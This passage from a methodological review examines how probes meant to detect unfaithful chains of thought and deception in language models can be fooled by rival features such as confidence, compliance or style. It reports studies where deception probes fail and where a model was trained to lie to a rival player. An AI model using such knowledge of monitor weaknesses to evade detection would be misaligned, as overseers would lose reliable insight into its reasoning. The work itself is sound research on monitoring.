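A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this, using probes that predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe on these meaningless labels. Such a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define:

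selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two scored about the same on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut.

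*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, which would have made it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Each word always gets the same random label in such a task, so a model's representation of the word may make the label easy to learn.

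Researchers have adapted the method to chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffle the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, the real probes' AUROCs were on average 0.284 higher than the control probes', and for Qwen-2.5-7B they were 0.263 higher, so the real probes detected more than position. A similar control for unfaithfulness would shuffle labels among chains of about the same length.

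The shuffle works because the researchers chose the rival explanation in advance and preserved it. Purely random labels wouldn't reveal a rival such as confidence. A probe that detected only low confidence would do well on the unfaithfulness labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high.

Random directions are another useful baseline, because a direction chosen at random may separate two groups of activations fairly well if the groups differ in many ways. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tested deception probes on pairs of responses to the same item, only one of which was flagged. For a Qwen model, the best probe that used the whole response reached 0.685, but 5% of random directions scored above 0.728. The probe's result could therefore easily have come from a direction unrelated to deception. Probes for unfaithfulness should have to beat the same baseline, particularly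 when they are trained on only a few dozen examples.

### Why a probe uses a rival it doesn't need

A probe may rely on confidence even when the activations encode unfaithfulness clearly. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that the usual training procedure can put weight on the features of a correlated concept, even when separate features encode the target concept and are enough on their own for 100% accuracy.

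When many boundaries separate the training data perfectly, a maximum-margin classifier chooses the one furthest from the nearest cases. Unpenalized logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough. If a rival such as length happens to separate the cases nearest the boundary, using it moves those cases further away, so the classifier gives it weight.

Four invented cases are enough to show this. The first number is the strength of a feature for unfaithfulness, and the second is the strength of a feature for low confidence:

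| Case | Unfaithfulness feature | Low-confidence feature | Distance, first feature only | Distance, both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Unfaithful | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Faithful | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Faithful | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only the first feature and a probe that weights both features equally each classify every case correctly. The nearest cases are 1 unit from the first probe's boundary and √2 (about 1.41) units from the second's. The procedure selects equal weights because they give the larger distance, even though low confidence indicates the wrong class in half the cases. The equal-weight probe then misclassifies a later unfaithful explanation with values of 0.5 and −1, which the first probe would classify correctly.

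Kumar and colleagues also tested probes on representations that did not contain the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the other features in the data, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, as it should be. Accuracy rose as the correlation increased, even though the concept was still absent from the representation. In one of their data sets, the concept was sentence length, which they varied by adding the word "pad" ten times to some sentences.

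They propose measuring the problem on the cases where the usual correlation breaks. For unfaithfulness and confidence, these are the unfaithful explanations of confident answers and the faithful explanations of unsure ones. Their spuriousness score is:

ψ = |1 − (the probe's accuracy on these cases) / (a clean probe's accuracy on these cases)|

The clean probe is trained on data in which the rival takes a single value, for example only explanations of unsure answers. If the ordinary probe is right in 60% of the unusual cases and the clean one in 80%, ψ is 0.25. The measure works only for rivals that someone has labeled, and a clean probe trained on far fewer examples may perform poorly for that reason alone.

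### Data where the rival is reversed

The most direct evidence that rival explanations affect published probes comes from lie detection. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) built three data sets in which true answers appear with the opposite of the features that usually accompany them, and used them to test eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception.

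The first reverses the usual pattern in likelihood, the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. True answers usually have a higher likelihood than false ones. The prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and after many rounds the model assigns a higher likelihood to the wrong answer to the next question in every pair.

The second reverses the belief of a character the model plays. The system prompt states that the character, Nora, privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The correct answer, 42, contradicts her belief.

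The third reverses which answer follows the prompt's instructions. The prompt is to compute 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The false answer, "[11]", follows the format, but the true answer, "(13)", does not.

The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones with Llama-3.3-70B. A score near 0 means the probe followed the rival instead of the truth. The eight earlier probes have nine rows because one appears in two versions. The last column is for a separate test with role-played characters.

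| Training data | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Statements after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.824 |
| Statements after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
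| Stories with an incentive to lie | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.325 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 0.655 |
| New probe: chat statements plus reversed questions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

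Every earlier probe failed at least one test. All but one scored below 0.5 on compliance, and the exception ranked every pair wrongly on the test of the character's belief. The probe trained on pairs of true and false replies to the same prompt could not separate them by anything that depended on the prompt alone. But in each pair the true reply repeated information from the system prompt and the false one contradicted it, so truth was still correlated with agreement with the system prompt, and the probe scored 0.032 on compliance.

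For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions whose system prompt requires the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. They used both replies to each question and labelled them by whether they were true. As expected, the resulting probe passed tests for the rival explanations that this training data had removed, so the role-play test is better evidence. In that test, 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, answer questions falsely, and the researchers place both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. The new probe scored 0.976. The most similar probe, trained on the same kinds of statements without the added questions, scored 0.885. A version of the new probe limited to that probe's two topics scored 0.975, so the extra topic doesn't explain the improvement.

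A perfect score on reversed data is weaker evidence than it appears. In the earlier notation, reversing the rival means N = 1 − T, so the score becomes:

T + α(1 − T) = α + (1 − α)T

This still ranks every pair correctly whenever α is less than 1. A reversed data set therefore reveals a rival only if the probe gives the rival more weight than the target. To find a smaller dependence, researchers would have to vary the rival while holding truth fixed, for example by comparing the probe's scores for "[13]" and "(13)".

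On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 on role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues take this to mean that there are rival explanations beyond these three that no one has identified yet.

These results can't show which rival explanations affect unfaithfulness probes, because an unfaithful explanation, unlike a lie, may be entirely true. But unfaithfulness probes could fail in the same way. In the lie detectors' training data, truth correlated with compliance, and the probes ranked cases by compliance when the two no longer matched. Hint experiments have a similar confound, because unfaithfulness correlates with agreement with the hint. Likelihood could also become a rival explanation if a training set combined a model's own faithful chains of thought with unfaithful ones that someone else wrote.

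### False but not deceptive

Another test removes the target but keeps its surface features. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) applied this test to two published deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one built from instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other from stories in which a character has a reason to lie.

In these tests, the model produces falsehoods or lies without trying to fool anyone. It sarcastically completes "The Mona Lisa is a famous" with "underappreciated, and utterly-unknown masterpiece". In a game that allows only wrong answers, it describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. As an actor in rehearsal, it recites a student's excuse that "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."

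Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the sarcastic replies, the game answers and the recitals as deceptive. They flagged fewer than 36% of replies when the model paraphrased or translated someone else's lie, or played an alien newly arrived on Earth. When the model played a medieval peasant, the story-trained probe flagged 96% of replies and the other probe flagged 4%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to falsehood, role-play or deception as a subject, and not to an intention to deceive. The low false positive rates for paraphrase and translation make deception as a subject a less likely explanation, since those replies are also about deception. The alien result is hard to interpret because, in the example they print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. False positive rates also depend on the threshold for flagging a reply, so the test doesn't show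 whether real deception would score higher than sarcasm.

They recommend adding negative examples that resemble the target, and matching positives and negatives for topic, length, tone and style. For unfaithfulness, these negatives might include a model's accurate account of how it reached a false answer, or a one-sided argument that the user requested and the model labelled as one-sided. A probe that flagged both would be responding to bad or partisan reasoning rather than to unfaithfulness.

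### Labels that never come apart

Sometimes the training data make it impossible to tell two targets apart. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. A model that plays correctly tells an ally the bit and a rival the opposite.

When the model talks to an ally, the answer it should give always matches the true bit, so training a probe on ally trials to predict one is the same calculation as training it to predict the other. When the model talks to a rival, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them on those trials must add up to 1.

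Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing well, until it lied to the rival player in every test trial. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth, since a probe trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth.

Validation on more ally trials would not have revealed the problem. In a version with Llama-3.1-8B and instructions instead of reward training, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials for the same prompt, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

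The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. Neither limitation affects the argument about labels, which follows from the rules of the game.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison of motivated and aligned cases has the same defect, because the hint influences the answer in exactly the cases where it disagrees with the unhinted answer. Only the resistant cases would separate influence from disagreement, and collecting more motivated or aligned cases would not help.

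### Correcting for confidence afterwards

When a rival overlaps with the label only partly, researchers can try to remove its contribution statistically. Suppose that a probe's scores (P) correlate 0.40 with the unfaithfulness labels (L) and 0.60 with a measure of low confidence (C), and that the labels correlate 0.50 with low confidence. These numbers are invented. The partial correlation estimates how closely the probe and the labels are related among cases with equal confidence:

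partial r = (r_PL − r_PC·r_LC) / √((1 − r_PC²)(1 − r_LC²))

= (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √(0.64 × 0.75)

= 0.10 / 0.69, or about 0.14

Most of the original correlation is gone, but with 300 explanations the remaining 0.14 would still be statistically significant, so a paper could report that the probe predicts unfaithfulness after controlling for confidence.

That conclusion assumes a perfect measure of confidence. If its reliability is 0.7, noise has weakened both of its correlations, and each should be divided by √0.7. The probe's correlation with confidence becomes 0.72 and the labels' becomes 0.60. The partial correlation is then:

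(0.40 − 0.43) / 0.56, or about −0.05

The apparent signal therefore disappears. The original calculation had removed only the part of confidence that the measure captured, and the rest still connected the probe to the labels. The result is also sensitive to the assumed reliability, falling from about 0.10 at a reliability of 0.9 to exactly zero at 0.75.

A reliability of 0.7 may even be an overestimate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the confidence a model states depends on how the prompt asks for it, yet most benchmarks use a single wording. Different kinds of measure can also disagree. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), three Gemma 3 models passed a validity check based on whether they kept or withdrew their answers and whether they bet on them. When the same models rated their confidence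 from 0 to 100 on MMLU, the ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565), so controlling for them would have done almost nothing to rule out confidence as a rival explanation.

Adjusting for confidence does not rule out rival explanations that were not measured, even if the measure of confidence is perfect. The formula also removes only linear relationships, so a probe that responded only to very low confidence could keep some of its correlation after the adjustment. Under perfect aliasing, r_LC is 1, so the formula divides by zero and gives no result.

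A good design avoids most of these problems by changing the data instead of estimating what different data would have shown. For example, chains sampled from one prompt share every property of that prompt, including ones nobody measured. Matching explanations on a noisy confidence score is weaker because the matched groups will still differ in true confidence. It is safer to use unfaithful cases in which the model was clearly more confident in its answer than in the faithful cases. Low confidence could then explain a high detector score only if errors in measuring confidence were large enough to reverse that difference.

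### Rivals that belong to the construct

All of these methods can remove part of the real signal. Suppose a professor's hint makes a model less sure of its own answer, and this doubt leads it to adopt the professor's. Low confidence is then a step in the process that the explanation conceals. A probe that detects unfaithfulness partly through low confidence would be detecting part of that process, and a partial correlation of 0.14 would understate how well the probe works. Compliance could also be such a step if a model adopts a suggestion because its training rewarded agreement with users.

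Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the model's confidence in runs without the hint. The hint can't have caused any doubt found in those runs, so it is reasonable to control for that doubt. But if doubt appears only when the hint is present, it may be part of the hint's influence, and controlling for it would remove some of the signal along with the confound.

The choice also depends on what the probe is for. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says by default, as a helpful assistant, because a falsehood can harm users whatever character the model is playing. By that definition, a probe has failed if it doesn't flag the claims of a flat-earther character as lies. If a lie is instead a statement that contradicts the character's beliefs, the same probe is correct, and their training method would have removed part of what the probe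 was supposed to detect.

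## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose an unfaithfulness probe has passed every available test against rival explanations. Researchers often go a step further and steer the model, adding the probe's direction to its activations as it writes. If the model's behaviour changes, they may take this as a sign that the probe has found something real. What the change shows depends on which of three claims they are making:

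1. The information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict the label from the activations.
2. The model uses the information, so changing it changes what the model does next.
3. Unfaithfulness moves the score, so the score would rise if an explanation became unfaithful and nothing else changed.

A held-out AUROC is evidence that the information is decodable, while steering helps show whether the model uses it. Steering doesn't test whether unfaithfulness causes changes in the probe's score, which Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity requires.

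### Thermometers and thermostats

A probe could be an excellent measure of unfaithfulness even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. By the end of a chain of thought, a model's activations might encode that the text doesn't fit how the model reached its answer, without anything later in the model depending on that information. Steering along the probe's direction would then have no effect. Similarly, a thermometer is a valid measure of temperature even though raising its reading, by holding a match under the bulb, doesn't warm the room.

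A direction that makes a model mention hints might be effective for changing explanations but a poor guide to whether any particular explanation is faithful. Similarly, turning up a thermostat's dial warms the room, but the dial's setting is a poor measure of the temperature when a window is open.

The best place to steer may also differ from the best place to measure, because steering along a direction can influence an explanation only while the model is still writing it, and a score can reflect the explanation only once the text exists.

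There is still good reason to care whether the model uses the signal. A signal that merely correlates with unfaithfulness may stop doing so when conditions change, as happened with the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested on reversed data. Further training could also erase an unused signal without changing the model's behaviour. A signal that the explanations depend on is less likely to disappear while the explanations stay the same.

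But this is mainly an argument against signals with no causal connection to unfaithfulness. Ice cream sales track the temperature only until the shops close, whereas mercury keeps tracking it because heat makes mercury expand. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, but physicists understand it well enough to know its limits. Nobody understands unfaithfulness probes that well, so evidence that the model uses a direction is some reassurance that the direction isn't merely correlated with unfaithfulness. It is no guarantee, because the model might also produce unfaithful explanations by a route that bypasses the direction.

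### Removing what a probe reads

An early way to test for use was to delete the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and removed its direction w from each activation h:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

Afterwards w·h′ = 0, so the original probe gives every case the same score. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so they repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Because any damage to the activations might hurt its predictions, they compared this result with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

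BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
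| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the most common label, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers, so the result shows only that the final prediction step didn't need it. They also found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property harmed word prediction. That comparison is weak because it covers only six properties and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738.

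Removing hundreds of directions is a crude intervention. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests, and in two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. They then tried a gentler method that removes one direction per label, computed as the average activation for that label minus the average for all the others. For detailed parts of speech, this meant removing 45 directions instead of 765. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but much of the damage in the original tests came from the removal method.

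Researchers could apply the same test to an unfaithfulness probe by removing its direction while the model writes and counting unverbalised flips. If there were fewer flips than after removing a random direction, the model probably used the information. If the number didn't change, the model might have another copy of the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, contrasts removal with activation patching, which tests whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Steering is closer to patching, because researchers add a signal and check whether the behaviour follows.

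### Steering the answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested both what a probe could decode and whether the models used it, on four yes-or-no tasks with five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The tasks were to spot anachronisms, check logical deductions, judge whether social behaviour is acceptable, and decide whether statements about sports are plausible. The probe's direction was the average activation at the last token before the chain of thought when the model went on to answer "yes", minus the average when it went on to answer "no".

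They also took 50 questions per task that each model had answered correctly and replaced its chain with dots, or with an altered chain that implied the wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Task | AUROC before the chain | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social behaviour | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
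| Sports | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

The model may still change an answer that a probe predicts this accurately. On anachronism questions, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly and the model hardly needed its chain of thought, but a wrong chain usually changed its answer. On sports questions, replacing the chain with dots changed half the answers. The odd format may have caused some of those changes, because the model got 77.8% of the sports questions right when the prompt asked for only an answer.

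For the steering test, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction at every token after the prompt, pushing correct answers towards the wrong option. As a control, they used random directions of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones for every model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, because random directions had less effect on them. The share of answers changed by random steering generally levelled off at around 50%, as one would expect if strong steering reduced a model to guessing between yes and no.

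This is good evidence that the direction can change the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model had committed to an answer before it began reasoning, because the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer and could have pushed it towards "yes" or "no" then. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer.

They also argue that steering didn't simply break the models' reasoning, because some of the steered chains were coherent. In one, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed. But GPT-5-mini judged that 108 of 200 sampled steered chains had a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow from it. Only 47 had a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it. The incoherent chains became more common as the steering got stronger, so the coherent ones are better evidence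 at low strengths.

Even the Messi chain isn't clearly unfaithful. The model may have fabricated the claim to support an answer that the steering had already fixed. Or the steering may have changed which fact the model recalled, in which case the chain accurately describes corrupted reasoning. Cox and colleagues think the direction represents general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a specific answer, which makes an effect on recall plausible.

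The results differed for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe's AUROC on anachronisms was above 0.9, but steering along its direction changed hardly any more answers than steering along random directions. The probe could therefore decode the answer, but there was no good evidence that the model used the probe's direction. Another steering method might have changed more answers. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models rely more on the text of their chains of thought.

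### Steering the model to mention a hint

Occhipinti and colleagues steered unfaithful chains of thought directly. Nguyen and colleagues tested how far such steering generalises, using Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. On GPQA they used four hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata, grading code and an unethical insider tip. In their steering tests on MMLU and BBH (a collection of varied reasoning tasks), they used only the professor's hint.

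The steering directions came from four methods. One subtracts the average activation for chains of thought that don't mention the hint from the average for those that do. Another does the same with template text instead of the model's own chains. The other two search for a direction that makes a chosen text more likely, either an acknowledgement of the specific hint or a general resolution to consider any hints in the problem.

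Their main measure subtracts the losses from the gains:

change in acknowledgement = (chains that started mentioning the hint − chains that stopped) / all chains

With the professor's hint, steering raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's chains that mentioned the hint by a net 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Counting only the gains would overstate the effect on GPQA, where 22% of chains started mentioning the hint but 16% stopped. That looks more like a general disturbance than a targeted effect. On MMLU, 29% started and 3% stopped. Steering had almost no effect on the smallest model, and Qwen improved slightly only on GPQA. The experiments didn't include steering with random directions, so it is hard to say how much of the smaller effects a random push would have produced.

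A probe's ability to detect acknowledgement poorly predicted how well steering worked. Averaged over the four hints on MMLU, the probes' AUROC was 0.89 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma-3 12B, but steering with the professor's hint worked only for Gemma. Within GPQA, AUROC and steering success were also unrelated across hints, although Gemma-3 12B's AUROCs ranged only from 0.61 to 0.66, too narrow a range to reveal a relationship. The experiment also doesn't directly test whether the models use what the probe reads, because the probe was used only to choose the layer and the steering directions were built separately.

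Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique representation, because several unrelated directions can apparently make a model mention a hint. On MMLU, all four methods raised Gemma-3 12B's acknowledgement of hints by 0.24 to 0.28. But on GPQA, the directions found by searching were almost perpendicular to those found by averaging, with absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.04.

The effect of steering depended more on the test setting than on the data used to build the direction. A direction built for one hint or data set and tested on another had roughly the same effect as the direction built for the test setting (correlations of 0.87 across hints and 0.97 across data sets). Some of that agreement came from measuring both effects on the same questions. When the group used different halves of the questions, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.75, though smaller samples also lower them.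 Directions that Nguyen and colleagues built for Qwen on MMLU or BBH worked on GPQA even though they had no benefit on the data sets they were built from. A failure to steer in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a direction is irrelevant.

To check whether steering made the models mention the hint more often by making them rely on it more, the group counted a hint as used if the model chose the hinted option. For Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, use rose only from 32% to 35%, while the share of those cases in which the model didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%.

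However, the same figures imply that steering had just as large an effect when the model didn't choose the hinted option. Mentions of the hint rose from about 59% to 86% in those cases, and from 69% to 95% when the model chose that option. Some of the extra mentions may be honest rejections of the hint, but the direction seems to control whether the model mentions the hint, regardless of whether the hint affected the answer, so a probe along it would detect mentions. The steering results for NeuroFaith raise a similar doubt, since subtracting a hallucination direction worked nearly as well as adding the faithfulness one.

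### A direction for overriding the source

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines a related failure, in which a model silently changes a document's claims when summarising it. One document reports that nuclear radiation causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o wrote that the document's study refuted this, even though the prompt told it to report only what the document said. Each document is paired with another that uses the same template but makes a claim the model accepts, so the two differ only in the claim.

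The researchers compared 82 such pairs in Gemma-3-27B. A linear probe told the two versions apart with 98.2% accuracy. In a separate analysis, a single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variance in the differences between the two versions' activations at layer 30.

Removing that direction raised the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28 in a hand-picked set of 30. It fixed 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries and made one faithful summary unfaithful. Steering along a corresponding direction at layer 25 raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% in a set of 100.

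These effects are large, but Zahraei and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for either intervention. They say they chose documents for the smaller set that the model had summarised unfaithfully, yet 18 of the 30 summaries counted as faithful at the start. They scored those summaries by matching keywords. When they used a language model to score a different subset, only 4 of 6 unfaithful summaries counted as fixed.

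The 98.2% is the probe's accuracy at predicting whether a document contradicts the model's beliefs. The model often summarises such documents faithfully, so this is not accuracy at detecting unfaithfulness. To test whether the probe tracks unfaithfulness, the researchers could take only the contradictory documents and compare the probe's scores on those the model summarised faithfully with its scores on the rest.

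Zahraei and colleagues call the direction they found an "override direction" rather than a representation of faithfulness. They projected it onto the model's vocabulary at layer 41 and found words such as "according" at one end and "despite" and "unfortunately" at the other, in several languages. They interpret this as a contrast between reporting a source and distancing oneself from it. The name is a little uncertain, because they steered at layer 25, where the same projection produced no interpretable words.

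### Changing faithfulness and nothing else

None of these experiments tests whether unfaithfulness changes a probe's score. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) comes closer, because its labels record what a model does with its written reasoning. The experiment inserts an error into a correct chain of thought by Gemma-2-9B and labels each case by whether the model carries the error forward or bypasses it. If the model bypasses a written step, its answer probably didn't depend on that step. On balanced data, probes that read activations around the error beat guessing the most common outcome by 13 to 29 percentage points. But the questions and errors differ from case to case, so a probe could do well by detecting which errors are easy to spot.

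A stricter experiment would change whether an explanation is faithful while keeping the prompt, explanation text and answer the same, and check whether the score changes. This is impossible with a single unaltered model, because the same text always produces the same computation and the same score. Researchers therefore have to change the prompt, the weights or the activations, and each of these changes introduces another possible reason for a change in the score.

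The change to the prompt could be as small as one letter. Take a question that the model answers with B only when a professor recommends B, and save a chain of thought that reaches B without mentioning the professor. Then change the recommendation to A, paste in the same chain and answer, and compare the scores. The professor's advice is no longer a hidden reason for choosing B, so the score should fall. But it could also fall because the hint no longer matches the answer. To allow for this, researchers could make the same change on questions that the model answers with B whatever the professor recommends:

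effect = (fall in score where the hint decides the answer) − (fall in score where it doesn't)

If the falls were 0.35 and 0.30, only the 0.05 difference could be evidence that the probe responds to unfaithfulness, and even that could reflect a difference in confidence between the two sets of questions. A pasted chain also may not explain anything the model did, since the model would probably not have written it after the professor recommended A.

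Editing the weights avoids changing the prompt. Researchers could reuse the four pairings of Zaman and Srivastava's edited models with the researcher and lawyer explanations, and calculate:

effect = (average score for the two mismatched pairs) − (average score for the two matched pairs)

Any constant effect of the edit or the wording cancels out, but a positive difference could still mean that the probe detects claims the model represents as false or unexpected. Researchers could check this by placing the same sentences in a quotation from a stranger, where they don't explain the model's answer. If the difference were just as large there, the probe would be detecting such claims whether or not they were part of an explanation. A difference near zero in the original comparison would also be ambiguous, because the edit might have failed or changed the activations so much that the probe no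 longer worked.

The remaining option is to leave the text and weights unchanged and block later tokens from using the hint's activations. The hint could then no longer influence the answer, so a valid probe's score should fall where the hint had determined the answer. But, as with deleting the hint, the score of a probe that detected only the hint's presence would also fall, so researchers would need to block hints that the model had ignored as well. Blocking those hints doesn't change how faithful the explanation is, so a valid probe's score should stay the same.

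## Method variance and the design of a full study

Even if blocking a hint lowered a probe's score exactly where it should, the result would come from one model, one kind of hint and one layer. Researchers make many such choices when they build and test a probe. Two sets of scores that share a choice may agree because of it, even if neither reflects unfaithfulness.

### What counts as method

For unfaithfulness probes, at least six choices belong to the method:

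| Choice | How sharing it could make two sets of scores agree for the wrong reason |
|---|---|
| How researchers produce unfaithful examples | Two probes trained on instructed rationalisations might both detect the style of an assignment |
| Who wrote the explanations | If another model wrote only the unfaithful ones, both probes might detect text that the probed model finds unlikely |
| Prompt template | Both might respond to a phrase or tag that appears mainly with one label |
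| Token and layer | Two probes that read the answer letter might both detect whether the answer matches the hint |
| Type of probe | Two linear probes fitted in the same way might put weight on the same rival feature |
| Who assigns the labels | A judge that misses indirect acknowledgements makes the same mistakes in the training labels and in the comparison |

Some evidence that authorship matters comes from spam detection. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, started with one to ten real spam emails and had GPT-4o-mini write more. Doubling the number of examples raised the AUROC of their best probes by 0.026 on average, but performance fell when they multiplied it by 10 or 20. They suspect that the probes began to overfit to GPT-4o-mini's style. The drop was visible because the test emails were real. If GPT-4o-mini had written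 the test spam too, the same overfitting would probably have raised the scores.

In a direct test for explanations, researchers would train one probe on a model's own chains of thought and another on chains that a second model wrote for the same questions, labelling both sets by the same procedure. They would then test both probes on new chains from the first model. If they can't collect enough of the model's own chains, they should at least have one source write both the faithful and unfaithful examples.

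The choice of judge may matter even more. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Sharing a score format (multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge) predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing the concept they were meant to measure, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. With only two format categories, judge-scored and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. The benchmarks don't combine every concept with every format, so some of the apparent format effect could come from the concepts. Still, a probe trained on one language model's verdicts may agree with another language model's for reasons that have little to do with unfaithfulness.

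Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve this. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five language-model judging protocols decide whether depression interviews contained evidence about particular symptoms. The protocols agreed 87% of the time, and by one measure their votes contained about as much information as those of 1.4 independent judges. The researchers explain that this isn't evidence of shared errors, because judges who are independently right can look just as redundant as judges who copy each other's mistakes. Suppose the truth is yes half the time, and five judges each get it wrong 5% of the time, independently. The votes of any two judges will then have a correlation of (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81, and the measure will come out at 1.38.

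Cases with known answers are more informative. Xu and colleagues also edited interviews so that they knew the correct verdict, for example by having a speaker withdraw an earlier statement. Human readers gave that verdict 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the kind of edit, while individual language models in a newer panel gave it only 4% to 28% of the time. Anyone who uses a language-model judge to label explanations should test it the same way.

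### Familiar and shifted data

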